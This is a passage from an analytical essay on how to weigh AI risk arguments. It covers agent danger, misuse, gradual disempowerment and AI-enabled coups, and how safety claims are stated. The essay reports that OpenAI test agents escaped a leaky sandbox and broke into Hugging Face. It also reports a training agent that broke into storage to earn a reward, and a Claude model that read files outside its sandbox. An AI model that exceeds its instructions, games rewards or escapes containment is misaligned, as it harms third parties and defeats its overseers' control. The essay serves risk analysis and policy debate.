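This evidence has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that it made mistakes and could have misled them. The agents also received requests and assignments from one another, which some may have treated as instructions. In that sense, some were doing what other agents, rather than OpenAI, had asked them to do.

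LeCun is closer to the truth if "asked" means "rewarded", because OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI had also trained the experimental model to be highly persistent. Jordan's claim that the company encouraged its agents is therefore partly right, though the encouragement was unintentional. Safety researchers expect mistaken rewards to be one of the main ways AI systems acquire unwanted aims, so the rewards explain the danger from agents here and give no reason to deny it.

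Geoffrey Hinton's view helps explain how agents can pursue a goal they were given and still exceed their instructions. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and that they may derive harmful subgoals from it. The goal of OpenAI's agents was to pass the test, and breaking into Hugging Face was a subgoal. Jordan is right that this doesn't make the agents self-aware or bent on destroying humanity, but neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators said it did.

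OpenAI itself calls the behaviour "misaligned", but says it came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between the models. The company has an interest in calling its own accident rare. The combination might also recur quite easily, since companies want persistent agents that can work together, and customers will sometimes give them impossible tasks.

Once the facts about the instructions are settled, much of the remaining dispute is about which cause to name. The breach needed both a leaky sandbox and agents that would exploit the leak. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger escapes, it is fair to blame the zookeeper, but that doesn't show that tigers are harmless. A security engineer will naturally point to the sandbox and a researcher who trains models to the training, though they may agree about everything that happened.

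LeCun's remarks suggest that competent engineering is enough to prevent incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security alone will not be enough as agents become more capable. The agents escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, which supports the researchers' view, because a company can't easily be sure that its next sandbox has no such flaw. But this was a single test with poor defences, so it is weak evidence about how well a properly defended one would hold.

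Jordan also thinks that people in Silicon Valley justify such experiments partly by assuming that China must be doing the same. He gives no evidence that this assumption influenced OpenAI's decisions in July. If he is right, though, better sandboxes at one company won't remove the pressure on other companies to take risks.

### Different remedies for overlapping dangers

Categories can be useful even when they overlap. If a drunk driver crashes on an icy road, the alcohol and the ice may both be to blame, but breath tests and road gritting are still different policies. The table compares the breach with a case in which a criminal orders agents to carry out the same attack, and with Critch's Production Web.

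| Remedy | Hugging Face breach | Criminal's attack | Production Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train models to stay within their instructions | Would probably have prevented it | Little help, since the attack is the instruction | Helps, but competition may reward companies that relax the limits |
| Isolate agents during tests | Would probably have prevented it | No help, since this is not a test | No help, since companies are using the software openly |
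| Restrict who can use the most capable models | No help, since OpenAI was the user | Useful, unless the criminal steals a model or downloads an open one | Little help if ordinary companies qualify |
| Change the rules under which companies compete | Might have helped if competition made OpenAI careless | Little help | Probably essential |

No single remedy works in all three cases. Ngo's proposal is therefore more useful for defending against attacks than for deciding how to prevent them. A company that hosts data can prepare for hostile agents without knowing who sent them, but a government that wants fewer attacks needs to know whether to regulate training, access or competition.

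The same event can still be evidence about more than one danger. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and calls this a credible near-term threat. The breach supports that warning because it shows what such groups can do. It is also evidence that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. These conclusions are separate, and if a future model never exceeded its instructions, that would weaken only the second.

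Someone who warns about both dangers makes a stronger case by explaining how one could lead to the other. If a dictator replaces soldiers with AI agents, for example, the agents might exceed their orders, as OpenAI's did. It is reasonable to discuss misuse and agent danger together in that case because the dictator armed the agents.

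## Which arguments against rogue AI also lower the danger to society

An argument against rogue AI can also be a reason to worry less about harm to society, but only if both dangers require the ability or trait that the argument says AI lacks. For example, if AI will never be able to run a factory, that is a reason to expect neither a machine takeover nor an economy that no longer needs people. The claim that AI has no goals is a reason to dismiss only the takeover, because an economy could stop needing people even if its machines had no goals.

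### Four routes that need no rogue agent

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, the AI only has to find submarines and missile launchers, and people make all the dangerous decisions. They have a similar worry about cyber operations. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, each government has a stronger reason to break into its rivals' networks first, and a crisis can escalate quickly. They compare this kind of danger to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

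In a second kind of scenario, many smaller harms add up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, AI repeatedly damages things society relies on, including markets, democratic institutions and trust. Eventually they become so fragile that a modest shock starts a chain of failures from which civilisation never recovers. For example, years of fraud and fake news might leave a country with weak banks and a public that believes nothing it hears. A cyberattack on the power grid that the country would once have survived could then cause it to collapse.

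Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is hard to test because it depends on a threshold beyond which society can no longer recover, and she leaves it to others to locate that threshold. Societies also repair damage between shocks, so a long list of harms does not show that the damage is accumulating.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that could end badly without any collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gives people influence even when they never vote or protest. If AI does the work instead, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want, and voting and consumer choice may become less effective too. Political scientists have long debated a mild version of this in oil-rich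 states, where a government that lives on oil revenue can ignore its taxpayers.

The losses can reinforce one another. For example, owners of automated companies can use their wealth to influence politics, and politicians can then remove the rules that protected human work. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent this. An AI that does what its company wants still helps the company replace its staff.

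*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this scenario as a flowchart in which capable AI becomes widely used and displaces workers, and people without viable jobs can no longer afford what they need to survive. It classifies the danger as unintentional, involving many agents, and possible at varying levels of AI competence. Much of the remedy therefore has to come after deployment, in how society integrates the AI and supports people who lose their income.

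In the remaining route, someone is to blame for the harm. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, consider how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI. Even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants, as a forum summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out, and these people can refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could remove this check: leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the abilities a coup requires.

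| Route | What the AI must be able to do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crisis | Track submarines and launchers well enough to threaten them | Fear losing the ability to strike back, and strike first |
| Accumulating harms | Make fraud, manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks easier on a large scale | Fail to repair the damage between shocks |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replace people in most of the work that gives them influence | Keep handing over work until they cannot take it back |
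| Seizure of power | Surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence | Give the orders, in a group that may be very small |

Any of these harms could happen without an AI that has unwanted aims, though such an AI could make them worse. They also require very different levels of AI ability. A coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe requires AI that outperforms the best human experts, while a fraudster can do a lot of damage with a much weaker system.

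### Five sceptical premises

The table lists five reasons sceptics give for thinking that AI will not go rogue. It shows an estimate of how much each reason, if it were true, would lower the three dangers.

| Premise | Agent danger | Misuse | Structural danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no goals of its own | Much lower, though a system may still exceed its instructions to finish a task | No lower, and perhaps higher, since an obedient AI will not refuse a bad order | Hardly lower, since companies and governments supply the goals |
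| People can switch AI off | Lower, if they notice the problem in time | Lower only if someone other than the culprit controls the switch | Hardly lower, since whoever switches off first pays for it |
| AI lacks continual learning and lasting memory | Somewhat lower, since long plans are harder to carry out | Hardly lower, since the criminal can remember the plan | Somewhat lower, since AI can replace fewer workers |
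| AI is not capable enough | Much lower | Lower, but some attacks need only modest ability | Lower, but some harms need only modest ability |
| People adopt AI slowly | Lower, since AI controls less of the world | Lower for armies and governments, hardly lower for criminals | Lower, if institutions use the extra time |

A lack of goals in AI would do very little to reduce structural danger. If an insurance company replaces 1,000 clerks with software, the clerks lose their jobs and the influence they had because the company needed them, whether or not the software has goals. Similarly, a system that finds submarines can frighten a rival government even if the system has no goals.

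If AI is a mere tool, the danger of a seizure of power is greater. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, but an AI that simply follows orders would not refuse. Developers could restore some of this protection by training AI systems to refuse orders to help with a coup. But a sceptic who relies on AI being a mere tool cannot also count on it to refuse.

The off switch is more useful, but it depends on who controls it and what they would lose by using it. A dictator will not switch off the AI that keeps him in power, and nobody else can switch off an open model that a criminal has downloaded. When the danger is structural, even decent people may have reasons not to use the switch. A company that turns off its AI loses customers to competitors that leave theirs on, and a government that stops tracking submarines cannot be sure that its rivals have stopped too. Kulveit and colleagues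 therefore consider the possibility that people fail to agree on a shutdown. Society may also rely on AI too much for a shutdown to be practical, as it does with the electricity grid.

Limited capability lowers every danger from AI, but "not capable enough" can mean different things for different dangers. A system might be too weak to take over the world and still strong enough to help a criminal attack a hospital. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Showing that AI cannot outwit humanity is therefore not enough to show that it is too weak to be dangerous when used for fraud or surveillance.

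This reassurance also lasts only as long as the limits on AI systems' power do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They rely on people limiting how much power AI systems get, and on slow adoption.

Slow adoption lowers the danger from rogue AI and some of the dangers to society. If few organisations use AI for important decisions, AI has less to take over, fewer workers lose their jobs and fewer institutions come to depend on it. But the argument does not cover misuse by criminals, who don't need procurement or regulatory approval to use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves separate their case about jobs from their case about misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the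 slow process of organizational adoption".

Their case about misuse depends instead on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They add that a biological attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and know things that are hard to learn from text. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns laboratory work rather than how quickly offices adopt new software.

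Slow adoption protects against only some seizures of power. A general who wants an army of obedient machines has to wait until the army has bought them, but the head of an AI company has the most capable systems before any customer does. The nuclear example requires only one or two armed forces to adopt AI, however slowly everyone else moves.

### Continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining lasting skills and knowledge from work done after training. People who are calm about AI sometimes point out that current systems lack it. A model can do impressive work on Monday and still repeat that day's mistakes on Tuesday.

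Narayanan and Kapoor's discussion of tacit knowledge gives the best reason to think that this matters to society. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down. A claims handler, for example, gradually learns which garages inflate their bills and which colleague to ask about flood damage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI developers will have to acquire such knowledge separately in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation when the work is complex. They also think it is difficult to let agents learn from real experience when mistakes have serious consequences. If they are right, systems that cannot learn on the job will replace fewer experienced workers, and people will keep the influence that comes from being needed.

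The lack of continual learning is a reason to expect slower disempowerment, but a limited one, mainly because a model that does not learn from its work can still improve if its developer collects a month of corrections and uses them to train the next version. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can copy AI systems for the cost of the computing power and quickly retrain them for new tasks, whereas human experts need years of training and cannot be copied. If 10,000 people each spend a year learning a job, that takes 10,000 years of human effort, but a developer has to teach a model only once for every copy to be able to do the job.

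Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies may not want to share sensitive data with AI developers, and that the law may forbid it in areas such as healthcare. What a hospital learns from experience might then never reach the next version of the model. But much work doesn't involve sensitive data, and a company could also retrain a private copy of the model on its own data.

Written notes can also partly replace memory. They are a poor substitute for skill, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face used them to sustain a project for days.

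The lack of continual learning is somewhat reassuring about rogue AI, even apart from the difficulty of long plans. If a model stays the same after its release, people use the version that its developer tested. A system that changed with every task could drift away from its tested behaviour, and different copies could drift in different directions.

The lack of continual learning may be less reassuring about who controls AI. If only the developer can change a model, the developer decides how every copy behaves, and an insider who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would need to do it only once. Continual learning wouldn't necessarily make coups less likely, since it might create other ways to corrupt a system. Still, its absence can reduce the danger from rogue AI while leaving the danger of a coup unchanged or slightly worse.

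The lack of continual learning does almost nothing to reduce the danger from a terrorist who needs AI's help for only a few weeks, or from a system that finds submarines. Someone who cites it as a reason not to fear an AI takeover can reasonably cite it, with less confidence, as a reason not to fear for jobs. They would need a further argument to extend it to every danger from AI.

### What the arithmetic shows

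Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI's unwanted aims have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and that misuse or structural effects have a 6% chance. If we assume for now that the two catastrophes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96 × 0.94, or 9.76%.

| Case | Agent danger | Danger to society | At least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 6% | 9.76% |
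| An argument removes agent danger | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| An argument halves both | 2% | 3% | 4.94% |
| Danger to society doubles | 4% | 12% | 15.52% |

A proof that AI will never have goals of its own might remove agent danger completely, but more than half of the total danger would remain. A weaker argument, perhaps that AI will be less capable than people expect, might only halve each danger but would still reduce the total more. This depends on the starting numbers. If agent danger were 6% and the danger to society 4%, removing agent danger would leave a total of 4%, compared with 4.94% from halving both.

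When the danger to society doubles and the danger from rogue agents stays the same, the total danger rises by more than half. A sceptic who said that rogue AI was no more likely than before would be right, but would miss this increase.

The weakest assumption here is that the two risks are independent. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that a person who attempted a coup with AI would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily have other people monitor it. Suppose there is a 6% chance that someone attempts such a coup, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20% if they do and 3% if they don't. The overall chance of a takeover is then just over 4%. Preventing every coup attempt would lower it to 3%, even if AI systems were no better behaved.

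The overlap also affects how much a sceptical argument lowers the total risk. With the original 4% and 6%, the total would be 10% if the two catastrophes could never happen together. If rogue AI caused a catastrophe only in cases where people or institutions would have caused one anyway, the total would be 6%, and a proof that AI never goes rogue would not lower it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against collapsing different causes into one universal equation for risk, and the effect of overlap is a good reason to take their advice. The arithmetic shows what follows from a set of beliefs about the risks but can't supply those beliefs.

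### Do the gradual scenarios assume too much?

The 6% in the example would be much too high if gradual scenarios were implausible. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, made the most detailed case against them in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). Jedlička argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues both rely on the largely undefended assumption that technology advances and people mostly let it happen.

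Jedlička mainly objects that the public in these scenarios is too passive. Textile workers smashed machines in the Luddite revolt of 1811–1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike over AI. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

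Jedlička also objects that the feedback in the scenarios only makes things worse. For example, lost jobs weaken democracy, which leads to more lost jobs. Real societies also have feedback in the other direction, because people notice what is happening and react, and they may even react before it happens. In a bank run, customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail, whether or not it was in trouble. In the same way, the expectation of superhuman AI could change politics so much that governments redirect or stop its development. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", and it could come long before any technical breakthrough.

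Another assumption is that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "global and permanent" disempowerment, but Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge. The European Union has stronger protection for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate, so what happens in one country may not happen in another.

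These are good objections to a smooth slide into powerlessness, and they make that particular scenario less likely, perhaps much less. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they are describing what current incentives lead to if nobody does enough about them, and that they propose remedies because they hope somebody will. If their warning helped provoke the resistance that Jedlička expects, it would have served its purpose even though the prediction turned out to be wrong.

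A more serious reply is that strikes work because employers need the strikers. If studios could make equally popular films without writers, a strike would cost the writers their pay and put little pressure on the studios. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about this loss of bargaining power, so examples from times when employers still needed people can reassure us only about its early stages. Even in those times, as Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to hold off a revolution, and complains that they say little about this possibility. The complaint is fair, but if their expectation is correct, resistance has to succeed before security forces have that AI.

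Differences between countries help only if the more cautious countries can stay cautious. One large region that kept people in charge would prevent global disempowerment. But if regions that automated faster became much richer or better armed, the cautious one might feel forced to automate faster too, as the stricter countries do in Andrew Critch's story of the Production Web.

Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe. The alternative to a smooth decline is a set of branching paths, some of which include violent conflict within or between states. A failed revolt could strengthen the people it was meant to remove, or a gradual loss of power could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The critique is therefore a reason to spread the danger to society over more scenarios, but only a weak reason to lower the total. It does not change the danger from rogue agents, since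 Jedlička says that nothing in the argument rules out an attempted takeover by AI.

### Would institutions adapt in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow change gives institutions time to adapt is more reassuring, and many historical cases support it. Companies in mining, meatpacking, steamboats and aviation once competed by neglecting safety, and regulation largely stopped them by making them bear the costs. The firms that took the most risks with self-driving cars have also tended to do badly. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had a stronger reputation for safety, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

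Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect people to run out of work either, because when a task is automated, its price falls and people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do. They consider systemic risks such as mass surveillance and the concentration of power serious but "unlikely to be existential".

But not every industry resembles aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe social media as a case in which market forces failed and regulators were slow to act. They suggest this is partly because everyone can see when a car crashes, but it is extremely hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular social harm. Gradual disempowerment looks much more like social media than like a car crash, since there might never be a single event that anyone could point to as the harm.

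Policymakers tend to deal with visible crises before invisible structural risks. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that this tendency is one cause of disempowerment, because neglected problems can become irreversible. Sahoo imagines government around 2049, so the paper cannot be evidence of what will happen. But the tendency is familiar, and slow adoption could make it worse because slow changes are easier to ignore.

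Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made it clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for the World Bank describe the world as on track to deal with catastrophic risks, though with work still to do. But he and Kapoor call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate, which they say American government has become bad at. Their advice may well be right, but it doesn't show that institutions will follow it.

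*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, criticizes the analogy with earlier technologies. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to what came before. This seems logically right. People stayed in charge of factories after electricity arrived because electricity could not manage a factory, not because it spread slowly.

Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can do at time *t* and the ability of people and institutions to understand and restrain them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap, and a wider gap need not mean disaster if the margin of safety was large to begin with. But the formula shows why slow progress is not enough by itself, since the gap still widens if institutions adapt more slowly than AI's power grows.

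Adaptation also faces a problem specific to disempowerment, because the institutions that are supposed to adapt might stop needing people. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to protect that work. If it came to depend on taxes from a few automated companies, it would have less reason to do so, however much time it had. The argument from adaptation is therefore much stronger for car safety, where the regulator's incentives stay the same, than for disempowerment, which could change them.

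Competition between countries is an even harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have little reason to race each other into unsafe AI, because most accidents hurt the country that has them. But they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument does not cover the nuclear example. Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress that no international authority can impose rules on rival states, though they find some hope in the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States left that treaty in 2002, which supports their caution that such successes may be temporary.

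### Observations that would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about the future, but some of it can be tested with measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much of the content people consume comes from AI. For the state, they would track the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and whether voting still changes what governments do.

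None of these figures would be decisive alone. Labour's share of income can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and a law can be complicated because people wrote it badly. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people can hand over work without losing power, so long as they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and can revise the arrangement. A better test would measure whether people can take the work back. A tax office could try running for a week without its AI, as some organisations already rehearse for power cuts. If most offices managed it every year, the off switch would protect much better against structural danger than the table above indicates. If fewer managed it each time, that would be evidence of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

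Jedlička's predictions about protest differ from those of Kulveit and colleagues. Both could accept that strikes and new laws will slow AI down in industries that still rely on people, so the informative cases are industries where AI already does most of the work. If people in those industries can still win concessions, Jedlička is right that resistance does not depend on being needed. If people win concessions only where employers still need them, Kulveit and colleagues are right to worry about leverage.

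Narayanan and Kapoor treat the rate of adoption as a key measure, and when they wrote their essay they knew of no case where AI had been adopted rapidly for highly consequential tasks. Several such cases would weaken their argument, particularly if regulators responded only after the damage. Slow adoption would only partly support it, because we would also need evidence that institutions were using the time.

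The argument from continual learning can be tested separately. It predicts that when companies replace staff with regularly retrained models, mainly beginners will lose their jobs, because tacit knowledge protects experienced staff. If experienced staff lose their jobs just as quickly, the lack of continual learning was never much of a barrier to replacing them.

Seizures of power are the hardest to learn about in advance, since a successful one would provide evidence too late to prevent it. But researchers can test one of the conditions for a seizure by giving a model a secret loyalty and asking outside inspectors, who don't know what it is, to find it. If inspectors could reliably find loyalties hidden by skilled opponents, a plotter would find it much harder to rely on them. That would still not stop a leader who controlled the AI openly.

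## How to state each claim precisely

Neither "current AI is not dangerous" nor "AI could kill us all" gives a listener enough information to test it. A precise claim about danger from AI answers seven questions:

1. Which systems does the claim cover?
2. Over what period?
3. In what deployment, meaning who uses the systems, for what, and with access to what?
4. What harm, and how severe?
5. By what cause: the system's own aims, a user's aims, or nobody's?
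6. How probable is the harm, and compared with what baseline?
7. With which safeguards in place?

People can leave some of these questions unanswered in casual conversation because the context often makes the answers clear. But in a policy argument, each unanswered question makes a particular mistake easier.

### What goes wrong when an answer is missing

In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from one of Anthropic's models automating research. This conclusion covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In a footnote to an updated review, METR (2026) pointed out that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic had published a risk assessment in April. A reader who remembered only that METR considered Anthropic's AI low-risk would wrongly apply the conclusion to Mythos Preview. "Current AI" is also ambiguous because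 companies have models that the public cannot use. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than the best one Anthropic had released.

A probability means little without a time period. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year and stays constant, the chance over 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Assessments also go out of date. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that would have seemed acceptable a year earlier but now seems long.

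Evidence from one deployment may not hold in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences, and nobody told the pilots about them. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Similarly, a chatbot's record of answering millions of questions harmlessly is weak evidence of what the same model will do when a company gives it passwords and leaves it to work overnight.

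Leaving out the severity makes true statements look inconsistent. In the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It also disclosed that during a partner's test the model had exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. The rating is consistent with the incident because reading those files was not a catastrophe. Someone who drops the word "catastrophic" may conclude that Anthropic contradicted itself, or that the incident doesn't matter. The speaker also has to define "catastrophic", since Swoboda and colleagues found that people use the terms for severity loosely.

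If a claim that AI is not dangerous doesn't specify the cause of harm, people can support it with evidence about a different cause. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) compares a general-purpose AI system to a hammer, which someone can use as a weapon or hurt a person with by accident. "This hammer will not attack you" is true, but you could still be hurt in either of those ways.

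The cause named in a question can also affect the numbers that experts give. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts published a survey of machine-learning researchers. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. The median was 10% in another group, which estimated the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome.

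Taken together, these answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Respondents may have made the common mistake of judging a specific, easily imagined event to be likelier than a broader one that includes it. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because most people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. A third group, asked about AI advances within the next 100 years, gave a median of 5%, the same as the group with no time limit. People can therefore cite the same survey for 5% or 10%, depending on how frightening they want the figure to be. Neither figure is the probability that AI will kill everyone, because all three questions also counted a permanent loss of power.

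Words such as "low" are even harder to interpret than percentages. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of an earlier system card from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed section. In August it raised its assessment from "very low" to "low", this time because it had changed its mind. Readers can't tell from these words how much the probability rose. Engineers sometimes avoid this problem by defining their terms. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example in which an "occasional" hazard has a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. That range is wide, but people can check it.

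The baseline matters just as much. Suppose a company approves each new model if it is no more than 10% riskier than the one before. Each increase looks small, but after ten updates the risk could be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). If companies instead measure the risk their model adds to a world where competitors sell similar ones, each might truthfully report that its own model adds almost none, even if all the models together are very dangerous. thezvi praises Anthropic for estimating both the absolute risk and the risk it adds given that other developers exist.

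Safeguards are the easiest answer to forget because users often can't see them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic treats that model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It considers the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible" because of its protections, which include filters during conversations and security against theft of the model. A stolen copy would run without the filters, so "Claude is low-risk" would no longer apply to it.

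A claim that assumes working monitoring should also include evidence that the monitoring works, including how well it has been tested. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents during tests in which they unintentionally had internet access, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

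### How safety engineers state claims

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases to make people fill in these details. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a claim that can be true or false, evidence such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

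Lee and colleagues sort claims about AI systems into several types. The table gives a shortened version of their example for each type, with one way the claim could fail.

| Type of claim | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved companies | Staff start using it for something else |
| Marginal | It is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant tests of misuse | The previous version was unsafe, or the tests miss the danger |
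| Constrained | It is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources | An outsider gains access |
| Envelope-constrained | It is safe within tested limits, and stops or hands over to a human outside them | It does not notice that it has left them |
| Capability-limited by outside controls | It cannot connect to the internet | The sandbox leaks |
| Capability-limited by its own nature | It cannot start tasks without explicit human instruction | The instruction is itself harmful |

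Even the absolute claim specifies a use and a setting. A safety engineer would consider the claim "the system is safe" incomplete, because nobody could say which tests would support it.

Sceptics who call AI a mere tool are making a claim like the one in the last row, but that claim doesn't rule out harm from a system carrying out an instruction. OpenAI's agents, for example, had a task from humans when they attacked Hugging Face.

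For open models, it matters whether safety comes from outside controls or from the system itself. If a model refuses dangerous requests only because the company runs a separate filter, anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filter. Downloading a model that lacks the necessary knowledge doesn't supply that knowledge, although further training might. Two companies could therefore report the same refusal rate while making very different claims about what happens once their models are public.

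Safety cases can be vague too. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often relied on a baseline without establishing whether it was safe. No more than 10% linked their claims to monitoring after deployment and to decisions about how to act on the results. This gap is serious for AI because a developer can update a model, or a customer can give it new tools, after the assessment. An aircraft's software normally stays fixed after certification, so the original evidence remains relevant for longer.

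A deeper problem, according to Kroll and colleagues, is that in safety science, safety is an emergent property, which means that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and is hard to find by examining them separately. The parts include the technology's operators and the incentives of the organisation that runs it. Accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. François and colleagues agree that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model.

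A machine can meet its specification and still be unsafe. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a self-driving car is required to move into the correct lane before a turn, which it could do by swerving in front of a lorry. The designer therefore needs a separate safety requirement, such as that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to brake sharply. Khlaaf objects to treating safety and alignment as the same thing because alignment concerns whether a system does what people intend, while safety also has to cover harm that results from the intention.

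Kroll and colleagues describe a similar failure in American healthcare. Developers built a model to identify patients who needed extra care and used healthcare costs as a measure of how ill each patient was. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that this measure would introduce it. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

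These arguments support asking about deployment and safeguards as well as the model. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, partly because they think such questions distract from how real systems fail. That seems too strong. The organisation around a model and the model's own tendencies both matter a great deal, and two models in the same badly designed sandbox may behave very differently. An investigator should be able to ask whether a particular model tends to exceed its instructions without assuming that the answer will settle whether the whole system is safe.

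### Statements by Anthropic and METR

Some recent assessments are much more precise than the public debate. The table compares three of them from 2026.

| | Anthropic on sabotage, February | METR on automated research, May | Anthropic on alignment, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Harm | A significant contribution to a later catastrophe | A catastrophe | Catastrophic harm |
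| Cause | Mainly the model's own actions | A model automating research and development in any domain | Misaligned actions by a model in a high-stakes setting |
| Probability | No "significant risk" | Very low | "Low rather than very low" |

Anthropic limited its February report to "threats caused largely by model actions", which clearly describes agent danger, and did not address intentional harm by humans. The report's conclusion could therefore still have been correct if Opus 4.6 had helped a terrorist. A newspaper that summarised the conclusion as "Anthropic finds its latest model safe" would have left out the limit on scope that made it precise.

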